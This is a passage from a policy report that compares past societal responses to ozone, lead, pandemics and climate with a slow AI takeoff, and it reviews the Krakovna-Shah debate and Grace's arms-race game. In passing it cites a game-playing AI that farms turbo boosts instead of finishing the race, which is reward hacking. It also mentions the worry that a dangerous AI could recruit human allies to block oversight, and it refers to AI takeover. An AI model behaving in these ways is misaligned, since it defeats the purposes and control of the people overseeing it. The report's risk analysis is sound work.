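| Visibility of harm | Gradual, easily taken for bad weather | Obvious, but late | None before 1985 | Dead fish | Poisoned workers, then hidden | Almost none |
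| Time available | Decades | Years before an outbreak, weeks after | Decades | Decades | Decades | Probably centuries |
| Years from warning to rule | 25 (Finland) | 4 (Health Regulations) | 4 (United States) | 16 (West Germany) | 51 (United States) | 25 (duty to search) |

### What goes with early action?

Ozone is the only case in which governments acted both early and effectively. They revised the Health Regulations just as quickly after SARS, but most countries did not meet the requirements.

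Every feature in the table has an exception. Preparing for pandemics and searching for asteroids were cheap, and no industry opposed them, yet governments underfunded both. The lead additive had fewer producers than CFCs and substitutes from the beginning, but it got the slowest response of all. A few producers are easier to regulate, but they may also find it easier to control the research.

How much a country gains from acting alone best predicts whether it will act on a warning. Sunstein lists seven similarities between ozone depletion and climate change, including long-lived gases, emitters in many countries, and harm that falls largely on future generations. He attributes their different outcomes mainly to what the United States expected to gain or lose. Rasmussen (2026), in *Climate Incentives*, points out that a country with 1% of the world, such as Britain, pays for its own emission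 cuts but gets only 1% of the benefit. Clausing (2026), in *Lessons from three global collective action problems*, also concludes that adequate incentives are pivotal.

But any country could have gained by removing lead from its petrol, whatever its neighbours did, and pandemic preparation would also have been worthwhile for a country acting alone. So incentives explain the responses to ozone depletion and climate change well, but explaining the responses to lead and pandemics also requires knowing who controlled the research and what voters rewarded.

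With six cases and seven features, some pattern would probably appear by chance. If each feature were a coin toss unrelated to the outcome, the chance that a given feature would match the outcome or its opposite in at least five of the six cases is 14/64, or about 22%. The chance that at least one of the seven features would do so is 1 − 0.78⁷, or about 82%.

The cases are not a fair sample either. This report covers them because people argue about them. Pessimists also choose their own cases. *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* lists the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War as reasons for concern. The cases also influenced one another. Diplomats modelled the climate convention on the ozone agreements, and the EPA tried out permit trading on lead before Congress used it for sulphur. Six such cases can refute a sweeping claim, such as that governments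 never act before anyone has been hurt, but they can't be used to estimate the odds for a seventh.

### Where AI falls on each row

AI's place is disputed on nearly every row.

| | Reasons to expect a slow response | Reasons to expect a quicker one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | A pause would give up profits, new medicines and perhaps military strength | Tests, audits and incident reports are cheap by comparison |
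| Number of producers | Copies spread cheaply once anyone can download a model | Few companies can build the most advanced systems |
| Available substitutes | Nothing else would do what a general AI could do | Narrower systems might provide many of the benefits |
| Gain from acting alone | Rivals may carry on and win | A country gains nothing from a system it can't control |
| Organised opposition | Companies and investors pay to defeat strict rules | Some of the same companies ask for rules |
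| Visibility of harm | People mostly see useful products | The 2026 break-ins made headlines |
| Time available | A few years at most once the takeoff starts | Warnings began well before it |

Both readings of the second row are right, but at different times. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Supervising the few companies at the frontier would therefore give societies time to adapt, as with Toner's adaptation buffer, but would not stop later imitators.

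The ozone treaty is the precedent optimists would most like to repeat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives, and money and technology for poorer countries. The help for poorer countries would be the easiest to copy. AI researchers have no consensus on catastrophic risk, and nobody knows whether narrower systems would satisfy people who want general ones.

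Opposition to AI rules looks rather like opposition to climate policy. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* points out that the cost of climate policy falls heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against the policy or pass the cost on. Strict AI rules would also fall on a few rich companies. In 2025, the magazine New Humanist reported on an investigation by two campaign groups, which concluded that industry pressure had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

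The fourth row is the hardest to settle, partly because "acting" means different things for different problems. Scott Barrett, the economist who explained the ozone treaty by its incentives, sorts shared problems by whose effort counts. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort, so one able country can do it for everybody. Protecting the climate or the ozone layer depends on the total effort of all countries. Keeping new diseases from emerging depends on the weakest effort. Not using nuclear weapons depends on mutual restraint. AI Impacts (2016) applied this scheme to superintelligence built by governments. It classed the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, and classed preventing one country from seizing the benefits, or racing to do so, as mutual restraint.

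Many pessimists worry about whether rivals can all hold back from something each of them wants. The six cases are weakest as evidence on this question because none of them depends mainly on this kind of mutual restraint.

### The replies to Krakovna

Other researchers raised several objections to Krakovna's comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Rohin Shah, who was then writing a newsletter summarising AI safety research, agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better, but he expected AI to differ in several ways.

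He thought the pandemic had created many new problems. In earlier epidemics, a country short of masks could buy them from a country without the epidemic, but in 2020 there was no such country. He expected AI failures to have much worse effects as systems became more powerful, but their underlying causes to stay much the same. He therefore expected researchers to be familiar with most of these causes a couple of years before the point of no return.

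Another reader answered that governments had also failed at problems they understood well. Shah accepted this and added a note to his comment that novelty did not explain the failure over COVID-19, but he kept his prediction about AI. Krakovna doubted that much about the pandemic had been novel, since anyone expecting a global respiratory disease could have foreseen a shortage of masks.

Shah's prediction depends on how much people learn from a small failure. He gave the example of an AI trained to play a boat-racing game, which may circle to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. Developers learn almost nothing if they draw a lesson only about that level of that game, while the lesson that AI systems sometimes don't benefit people is so broad that solving that problem would solve everything. The useful lesson lies somewhere in between, and Shah said he was not sure how to make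 further progress on the disagreement. In the pandemic cases, most of the lessons of SARS did not carry over to COVID-19, but the vaccine research on MERS did.

Shah also pointed out that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus but would be more than fast enough for AI if a slow takeoff left several years. He conceded that AI might never produce the kind of crisis that speeds up decisions. This weakens his argument, because governments acted that quickly when their own hospitals were about to fill up.

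Shah's strongest objection was that people can prevent a dangerous AI from being deployed, whereas with pandemics they mostly have to limit the damage from diseases that arise anyway. The plan for AI is to learn from the failures of weaker systems how to avoid failures in stronger ones. Shah said he would be pretty pessimistic about a plan that relied on noticing failures in powerful AI and then mobilising quickly. Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics too, by having less contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that this lowers the odds but said that current technology can't eliminate pandemics.

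Shah is right about the difference, but the option of prevention helps only if somebody takes it. American officials had that option with leaded petrol in 1922, before it went on sale, and did not take it.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected AI risk to become a party-political issue and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help block an effective response. Making institutions more competent would then require large reforms of democracy itself, and he reasoned that people would already have made any easy reforms. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions is generally very hard. She thought institutions in a slow takeoff might have a new way to improve themselves, by using AI that was powerful but not yet fully general, but she was unsure how well this would work.

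The record since 2020 partly supports Dai. American rules on AI changed with the party in power, but by the end of 2026 strict bills had backers in both parties, and opposition to those bills came mainly from companies and investors with money at stake.

Matthew Barnett objected to the analogy because he thought a pandemic is more like a fast takeoff than a slow one. The virus appeared suddenly, after a long time playing no part in people's lives. In a slow takeoff, AI systems all over the world would improve gradually, and their effects would be as obvious as the effects of cars are to anyone who goes outside. The harm from COVID-19 was much less obvious, because it took months of careful data analysis to show that the disease was worse than seasonal flu, and it mostly killed old people, whose deaths, Barnett thought, the public takes less seriously.

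Krakovna granted that AI would probably improve more gradually than a virus spreads, and called this a reason for optimism. She also agreed that the early 2020 response was a better match for a takeoff lasting months. But she did not accept that visible effects would make people worry. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would take the danger more seriously, and others would say their own robot showed no sign of trying to take over the world. By late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, which supports Barnett's view a little, although the slow progress of legislation supports Krakovna's.

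Some readers tried to forecast the response to AI from the pandemic as a whole. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* predicts that people will respond to AI as they usually respond to a crisis, neither excellently nor hopelessly. One reader replied that everybody might die even with a middling response. The result of such a response depends on the danger, and COVID-19 was never likely to kill more than a small percentage of people.

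### When a rival might build it first

The companies that made CFCs could sell a replacement, and nobody profited from leaving asteroids undiscovered. AI brings immediate gains, and rival companies and states are competing for them. Those that hold back may lose both the gains and any say over how others use the technology.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses a simple game to question whether this competition is really an arms race. Two sides each own 10 units. Building an advanced AI costs 1, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other owns. But if anyone builds, there is a chance of a disaster in which both lose their 10. At a 50% chance, the average results for one side are:

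| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so if both trust each other to hold back, neither has a reason to start building. If the chance of disaster in this game is instead below 45%, each side should build regardless of what the other does, as in an ordinary arms race, and if it is above 90%, neither should ever build.

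Grace stresses that she made these numbers up and that extinction is far more than ten times as bad as paying to build. If a disaster is 100 times as bad instead of 10, a side that expects its rival to hold back should do the same once the chance of disaster passes about 8%, rather than 45%. The 90% threshold for holding back when the rival builds does not change, because the disaster already threatens both sides and joining in at least avoids being robbed if things go well. So while greater danger is a good reason for neither side to start, it gives one side little reason to stop alone. Stopping alone would be a better choice in the game if a second builder made a disaster more likely, as it probably would.

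Much therefore depends on whether each side believes the other. Barrett has made the related point that countries coordinate well when they know where catastrophe begins and badly when they don't, because each can hope the threshold is a little further away. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before people could lose control of it.

### Technologies that people did slow down

The idea that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology is wrong. Grace lists many that people have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics:

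- The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Early genetic engineers stopped some of their own experiments and then agreed on rules for resuming the work, partly at a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975.
- Hardly any country has pursued human cloning or genetic changes to embryos, although changes that improved people's abilities could make a country more competitive. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison.
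- Many governments have restricted nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet.

Countries reached similar rules on many of these without a treaty. Grace thinks shared fears, stigma and local laws can coordinate people much as an agreement would.

Researchers at her organisation, AI Impacts, later studied three examples. Their paper, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even research into it. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas writes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. He thinks people underestimate how common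 restraint is because weapons that nobody built get little attention.

Several of these are examples of mutual restraint, which the six cases lack, but restraint can also do harm. According to AI Impacts, the limits on nuclear power have sometimes led to thousands of deaths a year, and the strep A ban may have led to many more. These cases are evidence that societies could heed warnings about AI, but also that societies sometimes heed the wrong warnings.

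The cases also differ from AI in important ways. AI Impacts is most unsure whether the companies and governments that held back could have kept much of the value they gave up. Cleaner air, for example, benefits everyone, whereas an AI company can charge its customers. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to develop, might not succeed and gave developers nothing to sell in the meantime. AI companies already sell products at every stage. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants produce about twice the waste of one, so limiting their number limits the harm, but a single very powerful AI might endanger everyone.

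Of the past cases, gene editing of embryos is probably the closest match to AI, since a country could gain by going first. But those gains would take a generation to appear, whereas an AI company can see gains from going first in its next quarterly results.

### Treaties take years

Governments agreed on the Montreal treaty 13 years after the first warning about ozone. They took 18 years from Odén's warning about acid rain to agree on cuts in sulphur, and 18 from the Charney report to agree on cuts in greenhouse gases at Kyoto. They agreed on the Health Regulations only two years after SARS, but they were revising an existing treaty. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes Montreal as a rare case of swift action and argues that major change to international institutions requires a crisis.

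Even a response as fast as the ozone treaty, which came 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, would be slow for AI. In that time, the software tasks that AI can complete would become 16 to 128 times as long, at the pace cited by the UN's scientific panel. Yoshua Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change and that "there's no guarantee we'll have the same window" for AI.

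The comparison is a little unfair to the AI case, because warnings about AI began before any takeoff. If a treaty took as long as the ozone treaty did, it would arrive in 2027 counting from Bostrom's 2014 book, or in 2036 counting from the 2023 extinction statement. Both dates may be optimistic, since ozone scientists agreed far more than AI researchers do.

AI might speed up the response by helping people test models, check a company's records or draft rules, but it can't hurry a parliament that doesn't want to vote. Suppose a treaty takes five years, one for research and drafting and four for bargaining and ratification. If AI made the research and drafting ten times as fast, the treaty would still take 4.1 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that even superintelligence might not dramatically speed up the negotiation of new treaties and institutions. It also notes that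 presidents and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge when a takeoff begins may well still be in charge when it ends.

The companies' public warnings are an advantage because they leave politicians less excuse for doubt. But New Humanist describes a pattern in which each leader trusts his own company to build superintelligence safely and fears what the others would build. A leader who believes this has a reason both to warn the public and to race.

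### The five premises

The argument against a slow takeoff has five steps, and some are stronger than others. In the strong form of the argument, societies use almost none of the extra time, and in the weak form they use some.

| Step | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A slow takeoff gives years of visible warning | Likely, if the takeoff is slow | Likely, if the takeoff is slow |
| 2. Climate change and pandemics gave decades of warning | True | True |
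| 3. Societies left those warnings largely unused | False | True of most countries |
| 4. AI resembles those dangers in the ways that matter | Unproven | Partly true |
| 5. Societies would largely waste the extra time | Does not follow | Plausible |

The first step holds, but years of visible progress would not bring years of agreement about what the progress means, as Krakovna's household robots illustrate. The dates support the second step, although the specific warning about coronaviruses was 17 years old in 2020, which barely counts as decades.

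The later climate record and the reforms in Taiwan and South Korea contradict the strong form of the third step. The weak form holds, since it requires only that most governments did far less than they could have.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Action on AI, like action on climate change, faces strong opposition and the temptation to let others act first. As with leaded petrol, a small group of companies holds much of the evidence. Unlike in either case, the makers of AI admit the danger. Soares's bolder version, in which failure on an easy problem predicts failure on a harder one, fits the past cases worst. Governments neglected pandemic preparation, which was cheap and unopposed, but phased out CFCs, which the industry had defended for years. Problems do not seem to fall on a single scale of difficulty with AI at the far end.

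The weak form of the conclusion is therefore better supported, though without a number. The share of avoidable harm that societies averted ranges from very little, in most countries before COVID-19, to more than 90% for ozone. Rivalry and speed are reasons to place AI in the lower part of that range. Ozone is the one good precedent for expecting the upper part, and it involved a product that its makers could afford to stop selling.
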